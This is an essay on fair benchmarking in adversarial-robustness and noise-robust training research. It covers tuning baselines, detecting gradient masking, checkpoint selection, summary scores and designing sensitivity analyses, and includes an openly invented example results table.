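IMA leads a baseline trained with a budget of 20 by 65 points on the weakest attack. Against a baseline trained with a budget of 10, it is slightly behind on three of the four tests and 3.5 points ahead on the fourth. With 400 scans, each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2.5 points, so IMA and the second baseline are about equal. The paper reports both baselines, which lets readers see how much the choice of budget matters. It reports only one version of TRADES, which scored 97.25% on clean scans and 12.75% on the weakest attack. Another budget or weight might have raised the score on the weakest attack a lot.

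Baselines can be weak across a whole field. Certified training aims to produce networks whose predictions a program can prove safe from any attack within the budget. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods with comparable schedules, the same certification method, and systematically tuned hyperparameters. Almost all did better than in their original papers, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

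An untuned baseline can also make people dismiss a useful method. Earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions such as blur and snow. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* found that it is a strong baseline with a well-chosen perturbation budget. A budget that suits worst-case attacks may not suit blur, so a test of adversarial training only at its standard budget is weak evidence of how well it can handle corruptions.

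A baseline probably needs more tuning if it scores lower than in its original paper, if it uses default settings chosen for a different dataset, or if its best setting lies at the edge of the range tried. Comparing even three or four values of the budget or weight on a validation set would have exposed the problem in the scan example.

### Weak attacks

A weak test attack can hide what a method costs. Pang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training that ends each training attack soon after it has changed the network's answer, instead of letting it run to the last step. The network therefore trains on milder examples. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one schedule for this early stopping gave:

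| Training attack | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Stopped early | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |

Stopping the attack early raises clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowers accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points when measured with PGD, but by 2.5 points when measured with AutoAttack. The change may still be worthwhile, because it raises overall accuracy whenever attackers control less than about 62% of the inputs. However, it moves the network along the trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness, while the PGD result makes it look as if the curve itself has improved.

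A weak attack can also put the least robust method first. Yang, Kong and Kim compared six methods on CIFAR-10, including GAIR-AT, which gives more weight to training images close to the decision boundary. Four of them scored as follows:

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| GAIR-AT | 85.44 | 67.27 | 46.41 |
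| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

GAIR-AT is 9 points ahead of every other method under PGD and last under AutoAttack. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which the loss is so flat around an image that PGD can't use the gradient to find the harmful perturbations that still exist.

Readers can check for signs of gradient masking. One sign is an unusually large gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. The gap is 21 points for GAIR-AT and between 2 and 4 for the other three methods in the table. It was about 20 points for Hou and Liu's network that takes the budget as an input. Another sign is that an attack with less information than PGD lowers accuracy further. The Square attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients, yet it lowered GAIR-AT's accuracy to 55.19%, well below its accuracy under PGD.

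A third sign is robust accuracy that rises with the budget. An attacker with a larger budget can make every change that a smaller budget allows, so the true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall. In the scan example, the TRADES network scored 12.75% at a budget of 1 and 48.75% at a budget of 30. The attack must have missed many harmful changes at the larger budget, even though it took 100 steps. More steps therefore don't guarantee a strong test.

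For standard image classifiers, the simplest remedy is to test every method with AutoAttack. A defence with an unusual design also needs an attack built for that design.

### Choosing settings on the test set

With early stopping, the reported result depends on which images are used to choose the checkpoint. Rice and colleagues observed that the published TRADES result used the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the test set. Their own figure of 56.8% for plain adversarial training was chosen the same way, so the comparison is fair, but both figures are slightly too high. When they chose the checkpoint with a separate validation set, the robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. This bias of 0.2 points is small compared with the 8 points gained by early stopping, but it is as large as the lead that some new methods report.

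Choosing on the test set favours methods whose scores vary more, so treating all methods the same way doesn't remove this bias. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has 20 checkpoints whose test scores vary by chance, with standard deviations of 0.2 points for the first and 0.6 for the second. The best of 20 independent draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The first method would therefore gain about 0.4 points and the second about 1.1, making the second appear about 0.7 points better.

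Such differences in variability occur in practice. The only technique Rice and colleagues found that could improve on early stopping was adding unlabelled images. Its test performance varied wildly between epochs even late in training, and the improvement appeared only at certain epochs. Those epochs may have produced better networks, but if we choose an epoch by its test score, we can't tell whether the network is better or the score was lucky.

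Yang, Kong and Kim also kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD on the test data. Their AutoAttack scores are probably less biased than their PGD scores, because they did not use AutoAttack directly to choose the checkpoint. Still, ARoW's final lead over HAT under AutoAttack is only about half a point.

A "best" accuracy reported without mention of a validation set is a warning sign. The remedy is to make every choice on a validation set, including when to stop training. For CIFAR-10, holding out 1,000 images takes only 2% of the training set. Accuracy on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but checkpoints from the same run mostly classify the same images correctly, so the difference between two checkpoints' scores is less noisy than either score.

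### Single points and summary scores

Suppose a paper compares two networks, A and B, on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.01 | 81.72 |
| Robust accuracy | 44.68 | 50.64 |
| Plain mean | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy if 90% of inputs are clean | 82.8 | 78.6 |

A and B score nearly the same on the plain mean, B scores higher on the harmonic mean, and A scores higher on a mix with 90% clean inputs. Both are networks from the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, trained with the same method, TRADES, at weights of 1 for A and 5 for B. If they had been labelled as two different methods, a reader could have concluded that either one was better, depending on the score.

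The harmonic mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r is 2cr/(c + r). Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, used it to rank methods because it penalizes models that give up robustness to inflate their clean accuracy. A small change in r moves the harmonic mean (c/r)² times as much as the same change in c. For network A, where c is 87.01 and r is 44.68, this ratio is about 3.8, so one point of robust accuracy counts about as much as 3.8 points of clean accuracy.

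That exchange rate is right for overall accuracy only if attackers control about 79% of the inputs, or about 72% for network B. Few systems face attacks that often, although a developer might also accept such a rate because successful attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. The rate also changes with the scores, and extra robustness counts most for the least robust networks.

Takahashi and colleagues trained a small network to imitate two larger ones, a robust one and one that is accurate on clean images. Their method extends IBD, which uses only the robust teacher. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the new method's harmonic mean was 64.16 and IBD's was 63.96. Both methods put 90% of the label-loss weight on attacked images and the rest on clean ones. An appendix shows that lowering this share to 85% raises IBD to 64.19, just above the new method's best score. Under the other three attacks,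 the new method still led by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These gaps are so small that the results support little more than a tie on this score, though the new method had slightly higher clean accuracy.

The harmonic mean doesn't correct for a weak attack either. B-MTARD, another two-teacher method, had the highest harmonic mean in the comparison under a one-step attack, at 72.07, and the lowest under AutoAttack, at 60.00. Its clean accuracy was 89.52%, 5.5 points higher than the new method's. If 90% of inputs were clean and the rest came from AutoAttack, overall accuracy would be 85.1% for B-MTARD and 80.8% for the new method.

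A summary score is useful when its weights match how people will use the model, for example when the share of noisy inputs is known. Papers should report clean and robust accuracy beside the score so that readers can apply their own weights and check the arithmetic. For example, in the same comparison, the published harmonic mean for RSLAD, an older method, is 62.91, but its accuracies of 83.40% and 51.49% give 63.67.

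### Comparing at matched accuracy

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* makes the point that methods are hard to compare directly when each makes a different trade-off, and calls average accuracy a poor measure of robustness. One way around this is to adjust each method's weight or budget until the methods have the same clean accuracy, then compare their robust accuracy. Yang, Kong and Kim published enough results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to do this for ARoW and one TRADES network:

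| Method | Robustness weight | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 82.41 | 49.63 |
| ARoW | 2.5 | 85.30 | 49.66 |
| ARoW | 3 | 84.65 | 50.11 |
| ARoW | 4 | 83.73 | 50.55 |
| ARoW | 5 | 82.53 | 51.33 |

With a weight of 5, ARoW has 1.7 points higher robust accuracy than TRADES at nearly the same clean accuracy. With a weight of 2.5, its robust accuracy is nearly the same as that of TRADES, but it is 2.9 points more accurate on clean images, so someone who happened to choose that weight and looked only at robust accuracy would have reported a tie.

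Networks rarely match this closely by chance. A developer can set a target, such as 85% clean accuracy on the validation set, and search for the weight at which each method reaches it. The developer can also interpolate between results from an existing sweep. Suppose a new method has 86.0% clean accuracy and 47.5% robust accuracy. In the TRADES sweep, a weight of 1 gave 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy, and a weight of 2 gave 85.22% and 48.22%. Linear interpolation between these results gives 46.7% robust accuracy at 86.0% clean accuracy, so the new method's robust accuracy is about 0.8 points higher.

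Drawing a straight line between the two networks is reasonable because a system could reach any point on it by choosing one of them at random for each input. Its expected clean accuracy would be the weighted average of the two, and its expected robust accuracy would be at least the weighted average, provided the attacker doesn't know which network the system will choose.

Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids the need to pick a target. Yang, Kong and Kim varied the weights of ARoW, TRADES and HAT on a WRN-34-10, and ARoW's curve was above the other two everywhere under both PGD and AutoAttack. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two networks, because no choice of weight within the tested range would reverse the result. The result still depends on the settings that all three methods shared, including parameter averaging. Without averaging, HAT was slightly more robust than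 ARoW in the single-point comparison.

When two curves cross, neither method is better overall, so the comparison should give the range of clean accuracy in which each method is more robust. If the curves cover different ranges of clean accuracy, as with the TRADES networks and the separate classes of Levi and Kontorovich, the methods can be compared at equal clean accuracy only where those ranges overlap.

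### Equal tuning budgets

One objection to tuning every baseline fully is that it takes too much computing time. Based on the training times of Gowal and colleagues, the grid of budgets and weights would take about 75 hours for one method and 450 hours for six. If full tuning were required, researchers with little computing power could not publish comparisons at all.

A fair comparison requires only that the baselines get as much tuning as the new method, not full tuning of every method. With ten training runs for each of the six methods, the same comparison would take about 90 hours. The methods might not reach their best possible scores, but the new one would no longer win merely because its developers had tried more settings.

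Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, argue for treating the tuning procedure as part of the method. Their benchmark measures how fast optimizers train networks, not how robust the networks are, but the same problems arise. It allows methods that need tuning 20 trials per task. Giving each method the same number of trials favours those that are easy to tune, which is reasonable because ease of tuning is a real advantage to users.

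The number of trials alone doesn't define a tuning budget. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW, a widely used optimizer, with 100 trials in a narrow range of settings and 100 in a broad one. The learning rate varied by a factor of 25 in the narrow range and 4,000 in the broad one. They then repeatedly drew 20 trials at random from each range and kept the best. For one image network on ImageNet, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. The broad range contained every setting in the narrow one, but 20 trials were too few to search it well. A researcher could unintentionally weaken a baseline by searching too broad a range, so papers should report the range as well as the number of trials.

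Reusing a published setting saves computing time but may not be fair on a new dataset. Dahl and colleagues looked for one setting that would work across eight tasks. For each of the four optimizers they tested, the best shared setting was at least 16.9% worse, in relative terms, than the task-specific setting on at least one task.

Methods also need to be tuned for the same goal. If a baseline is tuned for clean accuracy and a new method for robust accuracy, the new method may look more robust even if the baseline could match it at a different loss weight. When training times differ, giving each method the same computing time may be fairer than giving each the same number of trials. Takahashi and colleagues' method takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD, so 20 trials of it take about as long as 30 trials of IBD.

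Tuning done before the comparison begins is the hardest to equalize. The developers of a new method may have tried hundreds of versions on CIFAR-10 before settling on one, and a count of final trials leaves out that work. Testing on a dataset not used to develop the method reduces this advantage. If even a few trials per baseline would take too much compute, researchers can compare their method with the baselines at their published settings, but they should claim only that it beats the baselines at those settings.

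## Running and reporting a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis tests whether a conclusion still holds when the settings behind it change within reasonable limits. Researchers state the conclusion, choose the settings and ranges that could overturn it, train models across those ranges, and report every result with its uncertainty. They should finish the first two steps before seeing any results, because a range that happens to favour one method is easy to justify afterwards.

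### Stating the conclusion

"Augmentation beats stability training" is too vague to test, because one method may do better on clean text and the other on noisy text. A testable claim for a name tagger might be that augmentation gives a higher overall F1 than stability training when 20% of the text contains scanning errors. Overall F1 here is 0.8 times clean F1 plus 0.2 times noisy F1. The researchers should also state the smallest F1 lead that would matter in practice, such as 0.2 points.

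They also need to decide whether to compare the methods at the same settings or at each method's own best settings. The two comparisons can give different results because the same α has different effects in the two objectives.

A limit on the loss of clean accuracy can replace the weighted score. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* searched for the most robust SVHN classifier and found one with 40.0% accuracy under a PGD attack but only 70.9% on clean images. When the search rejected every model that lost more than 14 points of clean accuracy, the most robust remaining model had 38.3% accuracy under attack and 85.6% on clean images. The limit therefore raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.7.

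### Settings and ranges

A setting belongs in the analysis if a plausible change to it could shift the scores by as much as the gap between the methods. In this comparison η and α qualify, and the kind of noise, the learning rate and the stopping rule may too. Varying every setting is impractical, so researchers usually vary two or three, keep the rest the same for both methods, and list the fixed values.

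Each range needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results. If about 10% of the characters in a sample of real scans are wrong, noise rates from 5% to 30% span half to three times the measured rate. Weights from 0.5 to 4 cover most of the range in the name-tagging sweep. It also helps to decide in advance what to do if a method scores best at the edge of its range, such as extending the range for both methods.

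Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest stating the search space as part of the hypothesis. Researchers can also preregister it by publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before running the experiments. People disagree about whether preregistration suits computational work, where the useful range may be unknown at the start. For this problem, Bell and Kampman propose registering the tuning procedure instead, or running preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the final test.

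The fixed settings can still favour part of the grid. If the researchers tuned the learning rate at the default η and α, a model at α = 4 may score badly only because its training steps are too large. Retuning the learning rate at one corner of the grid, far from the defaults, takes little compute and would help check for this.

### Choosing a design

Suppose the noise rate η and the loss weight α each take four values, giving a grid of 16 cells. The simplest design varies one setting at a time, with all four noise rates run at the default weight and all four weights run at the default noise rate. These two sweeps share the default cell, so they cover 7 of the 16 cells. Coverage falls quickly as settings are added. With four values per setting, one-at-a-time sweeps cover 10 of 64 cells for three settings and 13 of 256 for four.

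The empty cells matter because of interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. If S(η, α) is the score, the interaction between two noise rates and two weights is

[S(η₂, α₂) − S(η₂, α₁)] − [S(η₁, α₂) − S(η₁, α₁)]

Each bracket is the effect of raising α from α₁ to α₂ at one noise rate, so the result is zero if α has the same effect at both rates. The formula needs all four combinations, but a one-at-a-time design with defaults η₁ and α₁ never trains a model with both η₂ and α₂, so it can't detect an interaction, however large.

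A full grid trains every combination of settings, so it can measure interactions. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* used a grid of five perturbation budgets and ten shares of attacked images, with ten training runs per combination, or 500 per dataset. Robust accuracy rose with both settings up to a point, then dropped sharply when both were high. A one-at-a-time sweep from a mild default could have missed that drop. The published plots show smooth surfaces fitted through the 50 measured points, so some of the smaller peaks and valleys may come from the fitting. Reporting the measured scores in a table avoids this problem.

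The third design draws a random value for every setting in each run. Sixteen runs then cover 16 noise rates and 16 weights, whereas the grid covers only four of each. Random sampling suits analyses with many settings, only a few of which matter. Its results are harder to interpret because no two runs differ in just one setting. Both methods should use the same random draws so that neither gets better values by chance. For two settings, a grid is usually clearer.

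### Seeds, noise draws and test items

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the settings. Suppose researchers train k models with different seeds and test each on m noisy versions of the same n test items. The variance of the average score is roughly

T/k + N/(km) + I/n

where T is the variance between training runs, N the variance between noise draws and I the variance between test items. Testing one model five times, as Namysl and colleagues probably did in 2020, reduces only the middle term. Training more models reduces the first two terms but not the third.

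For accuracy a, the item variance is I = a(1 − a). *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that this formula closely matched the variation measured on three classification tasks. With 50% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, regardless of the number of seeds.

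Testing both methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of the 10,000 images, the gap in their accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, compared with 0.71 for separate test sets. The methods should also share training seeds and noisy copies where possible.

The interval for the gap comes from the differences between paired runs. Suppose augmentation leads by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.4 points with five seeds. The mean lead is 0.20 and the standard deviation s is 0.16. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 × s/√5, or 0.20 ± 0.20, so this lead is barely distinguishable from zero with five seeds.

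Seeds are often not the largest source of variation in scores. Bouthillier and colleagues retrained models 200 times for each source, changing only that source. Scores varied most when they drew different training and test examples from the data. Changing the network's random initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search.

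They also showed why extra seeds help less than expected after a single round of tuning. All k runs reuse settings that may happen to suit one split of the data, so their scores are correlated. If each score has variance V and the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the mean is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

If the correlation ρ between runs is 0.2, the mean of 100 runs has a variance of about 0.21V. The mean of five fully independent repeats, each with its own tuning, would have a variance of 0.20V. Repeating the tuning takes a lot of compute, but varying the data split, data order and starting point together lowers the correlation and takes no more compute than varying the starting point alone. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, this took 51 times less compute than full repetition and, on some tasks, was almost as precise.

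To decide whether method A is better than method B, they recommend estimating how often A wins:

P(A > B) = (number of paired runs in which A scores higher)/k

They conclude that A is better if the whole interval for this probability lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. In simulations with 50 data splits, this rule missed about 30% of the improvements that mattered and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. Comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% and gave false alarms about 10% of the time.

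Five seeds are too few for this rule. If methods A and B are equally good, A still wins at least four of five paired runs 19% of the time, for an estimated win rate of 0.8 or more, and wins all five 3% of the time.

### A budget of runs

Training two methods in all 16 cells with five seeds each takes 160 runs. A smaller plan is to train each method once in every cell (32 runs), then add four more seeds for both methods in three cells chosen in advance, such as the default and two opposite corners (24 runs), for a total of 56.

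For most individual cells, the plan with fewer runs cannot show which method wins. Suppose the gap between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.12 points across seeds. If the researchers estimate that spread from the three repeated cells and assume it is the same everywhere, the interval for a cell with one seed is about ±0.26 points, compared with about ±0.11 if all 16 cells had five seeds. The plan can also miss settings that make training unstable, because one run may succeed where two of the next four would fail. It is a poor way to pick the best cell, since the top score among 16 single runs is partly luck.

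A grid with one run per cell can still show trends. Averaging the gap over the four noise rates at one weight gives an interval of about ±0.13, which is narrow enough to detect that the ranking depends on α even when no single cell is conclusive. A one-at-a-time design with five seeds takes 70 runs, more than the single-run grid, and leaves nine cells empty. For two settings, training once in every cell is therefore usually better when compute is limited.

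### The expected best result

A table of cells shows what each setting does but not how much tuning a method needs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the validation score that a researcher can expect from the best of n random trials. If v runs over the observed scores, their estimate is

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where P is the share of trials with a score V at most, or below, v. The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn from the observed ones.

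Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average when n is above 1, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Their unbiased version averages the best score over all possible groups of n different trials. With B trials sorted from lowest to highest, it is

expected best of n = Σ vⱼ × C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n)

where vⱼ is the j-th lowest score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take four trials that scored 80, 84, 86 and 90. For n = 2, the original formula gives 87.0 and the unbiased one 87.7. For n = 4 they give 88.6 and 90.

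The difference can change which model looks better. In a simulation with 25 trials, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula gave the wrong ranking of two text classifiers at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also found that 95% intervals computed by resampling the observed trials, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time with 50 trials and n = 20. It is safer to stop the curve well before n reaches the number of trials.

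Even with the right formula, which method looks better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and a convolutional network did better with more. Each trial took 39 seconds for the network on a GPU and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU, so plotting accuracy against time instead of trials would favour logistic regression even more.

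For noise-robust training, the score in these formulas has to combine clean and perturbed accuracy, or count only models that meet a minimum clean accuracy. The curve also depends on the range the trials are drawn from. In a survey of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

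Reporting only the best setting doesn't show how much effort it took to find. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods for inferring causes from time series in more than 110,000 runs, and reports each method at its best-scoring configuration. Computing that score requires the true causal graph, which a user doesn't have. The main results therefore show what each method can achieve with ideal settings, and a user should expect less. The paper's separate sensitivity analyses are more useful for judging how much less.

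### Multiverse analysis and sensitivity scores

Some choices affect the conclusion without affecting training. Bell and Kampman recommend a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, which computes the result for every reasonable combination of choices. A conclusion that holds for only some combinations is not robust. A simple summary is the share of combinations in which it holds:

share = (number of combinations in which A beats B)/(total number of combinations)

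Much of a multiverse analysis requires no new training. Suppose researchers have trained the 16-cell grid and saved several checkpoints of each model. They can then apply two rules for choosing a checkpoint, three kinds of test noise and three assumptions about how much text is noisy. That makes 18 analyses per cell and 288 in all.

The share of combinations that favour A isn't the probability that A is better, because the combinations reuse the same models, and adding several similar analyses that favour A would raise the share without adding evidence. The share is most useful alongside a list of the choices that reverse the result.

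Researchers may also want to know how much a method loses if nobody tunes it for each new task. One measure is the average score with the best setting for each dataset, minus the average score with the best single setting for all of them. Suppose a method gives these results:

| Dataset | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 90 | 91 |
| B | 86 | 85 | 79 |

Tuning α for each dataset gives scores of 91 and 86, an average of 88.5. The best shared value, α = 1, averages 87.5, so sharing α lowers the average by 1 point. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 3 points on dataset A and 7 on B, but it depends heavily on how far the tested range extends into values nobody would use. A small drop from sharing α doesn't make a method good, since a method that scores 60 at every value has no drop at all, so the drop should be reported beside the scores.

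### Two sensitivity analyses from 2026

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) varies settings to test a conclusion, though it is not about noise training. It studies a statistic that counts the main directions of variation in a language model's internal activations. A researcher can rotate the coordinates of those activations and adjust the model's weights to match, so that its outputs stay the same. Karasan found that the count often changed anyway, which makes it a poor description of the model.

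The statistic compares the activations with randomly shuffled copies of themselves. Karasan varied the number of shuffles (three values), the cut-off (three), the counting rule (two) and the choice of layers (four), and tested all 72 combinations. The rotation changed the count for 87% of texts at the original settings (95% interval 82.5% to 91%). Across the 72 combinations, this share ranged from 86% to 99%. These figures are medians over four pairings of a model with a type of text.

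The full grid rules out interactions between the four settings within the ranges tested. The original settings were close to the least favourable for the claim. Karasan also reshuffled without rotating, and the count changed for a median of 6% of texts, so random variation explains little of the effect.

The 72 results are far from independent, because they reuse the same texts and shuffles, with only one rotation for each of the four pairs. Karasan also designed the grid after the main analysis, and labels it as such. The grid provides good evidence that the four analysis settings don't matter, but little evidence about other rotations or larger models. Ranking two training methods that differ by half a point would require far more precision than this conclusion did.

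Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared five ways of turning a trained network into a short formula, using data from ten physics equations. They varied one setting at a time: the network's width (five values), the strength of a penalty on complexity (four), the number of pruning rounds (three) and the seed (three). This required 12 configurations instead of the 180 in a full grid.

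The sweep was still informative, because on four of the ten equations the method with the lowest error at the default setting did not have the lowest error across the sweep. Part of this difference may arise because the default results are means over seeds, which one very bad run can greatly increase, while the sweep results are medians over settings. On one of the four equations, the method that appeared best at the default setting had only one successful run.

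The significance tests are less reliable. The default configuration appears in all three sweeps (width, penalty and pruning), so it seems to be counted three times among the 12 results. The tests also treat the chosen settings as independent random samples, so the p-values depend on which settings the researchers included. The paper shows where a method produced no valid runs but leaves those failures out of the distributions. This could make a method that often fails look better than it is, so a report should count failures as results.

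Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't show interactions, such as a width and a pruning schedule that cause a collapse only when combined. In their abstract, they highlight a reduction in median error of up to 99.8%, the largest of the ten; the smallest was 13.6%.

### A model report

The following table compares augmentation and stability training using invented results. All scores are validation F1, averaged over five seeds. The last column shows augmentation's lead in overall F1 when 20% of the text is noisy, and each lead has a 95% interval of ±0.11.

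| η | α | Augmentation, clean | Augmentation, noisy | Stability, clean | Stability, noisy | Augmentation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 | 84.7 | −0.14 |
| 5% | 1 | 92.5 | 84.9 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 2 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 4 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 92.5 | 85.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 | −0.24 |
| 10% (default) | 1 (default) | 92.5 | 86.3 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 0.20 |
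| 10% | 2 | 92.3 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 4 | 92.0 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 86.3 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 87.1 | −0.22 |
| 20% | 1 | 92.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 2 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 4 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 87.0 | −0.10 |
| 30% | 1 | 92.1 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 87.0 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 2 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 0.56 |
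| 30% | 4 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 0.98 |

A paragraph to accompany the table could read:

> At the default settings, augmentation leads by 0.20 ± 0.11 points. It also leads in the other cells with α of 1 or more, except at η = 5% and α = 1, where neither method clearly leads. At α = 0.5, stability training scores higher at all four noise rates, by more than the interval at three of them. On the validation set, augmentation does best at η = 10% and α = 1, and stability training at η = 20% and α = 0.5. On the test set, these two settings score 91.1 and 91.2, a difference of 0.1 ± 0.2. Stability training did best at the lowest weight in the grid, so a lower weight might improve it. The analysis took 160 training runs, none of which failed. The intervals cover training seeds and noise draws, but not the choice of sentences.

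About one of 16 separate 95% intervals will miss its true value by chance. Widening them to ±0.16 reduces the chance of any miss to about 5%. Two of the reversed cells still clearly favour stability training, and 11 cells still favour augmentation.

The effect of α on augmentation's overall F1 depends on the noise rate. Raising α from 0.5 to 4 adds 0.10 points at a noise rate of 5% and removes 0.64 at 30%. A sweep at the default noise rate can't reveal this interaction. At that rate, F1 stays between 91.00 and 91.26 at every weight, so a paper could have reported the same results as "our method is not sensitive to α". That claim would be narrowly true, but it would also omit that the choice of α changes which method performs best. Zhang and colleagues' similar claim about TRADES had the same weakness.

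The table also allows a comparison by tuning effort. The unbiased formula gives the expected best overall F1 for someone who tries n of the 16 cells at random:

| Cells tried | Augmentation | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.99 | 90.69 |
| 4 | 91.18 | 91.16 |
| 8 | 91.23 | 91.27 |
| 16 | 91.26 | 91.34 |

Augmentation is the better choice for a developer who can't tune at all. After four trials the methods are practically equal, and stability training's small lead with more trials is within the uncertainty.

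Readers can also apply their own estimate of how much text is noisy. Augmentation is ahead in 13 of the 16 cells if 5% of the text has scanning errors, in 12 if 20% does, and in 10 if half does.

### How wide the range should be

Critics may object, with some reason, that a wide enough range overturns any result. At α = 0 both objectives become ordinary training, so neither method can outperform the other, and at a very high α stability training may fail completely. Someone who wanted to discredit a comparison could always include such values.

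The choice of range can also mislead unintentionally. In the invented results, a researcher who tried only loss weights (α) of 1, 2 and 4 would find augmentation ahead in all 12 cells, while one who tried only α = 0.5 would find stability training ahead in all four. Both ranges look reasonable in isolation, so researchers have to base the range on the expected noise, earlier studies or the limits of stable training.

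Researchers can ignore a reversal among settings that nobody would choose, and they can define such settings beforehand, for example as those where either method scores below ordinary training. If the ordinarily trained tagger had an overall F1 of 89.9, this rule would remove only the cell with η = 30% and α = 4, where augmentation has its largest lead. The reversal at α = 0.5 would remain, and it matters because stability training gets its best scores there.

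The objection is strongest against a verdict of "robust" or "not robust", which depends entirely on the range tested. It is much weaker against a report that the ranking reverses between α = 0.5 and α = 1, because extending the grid to α = 16 might reveal another reversal but would not change that finding.
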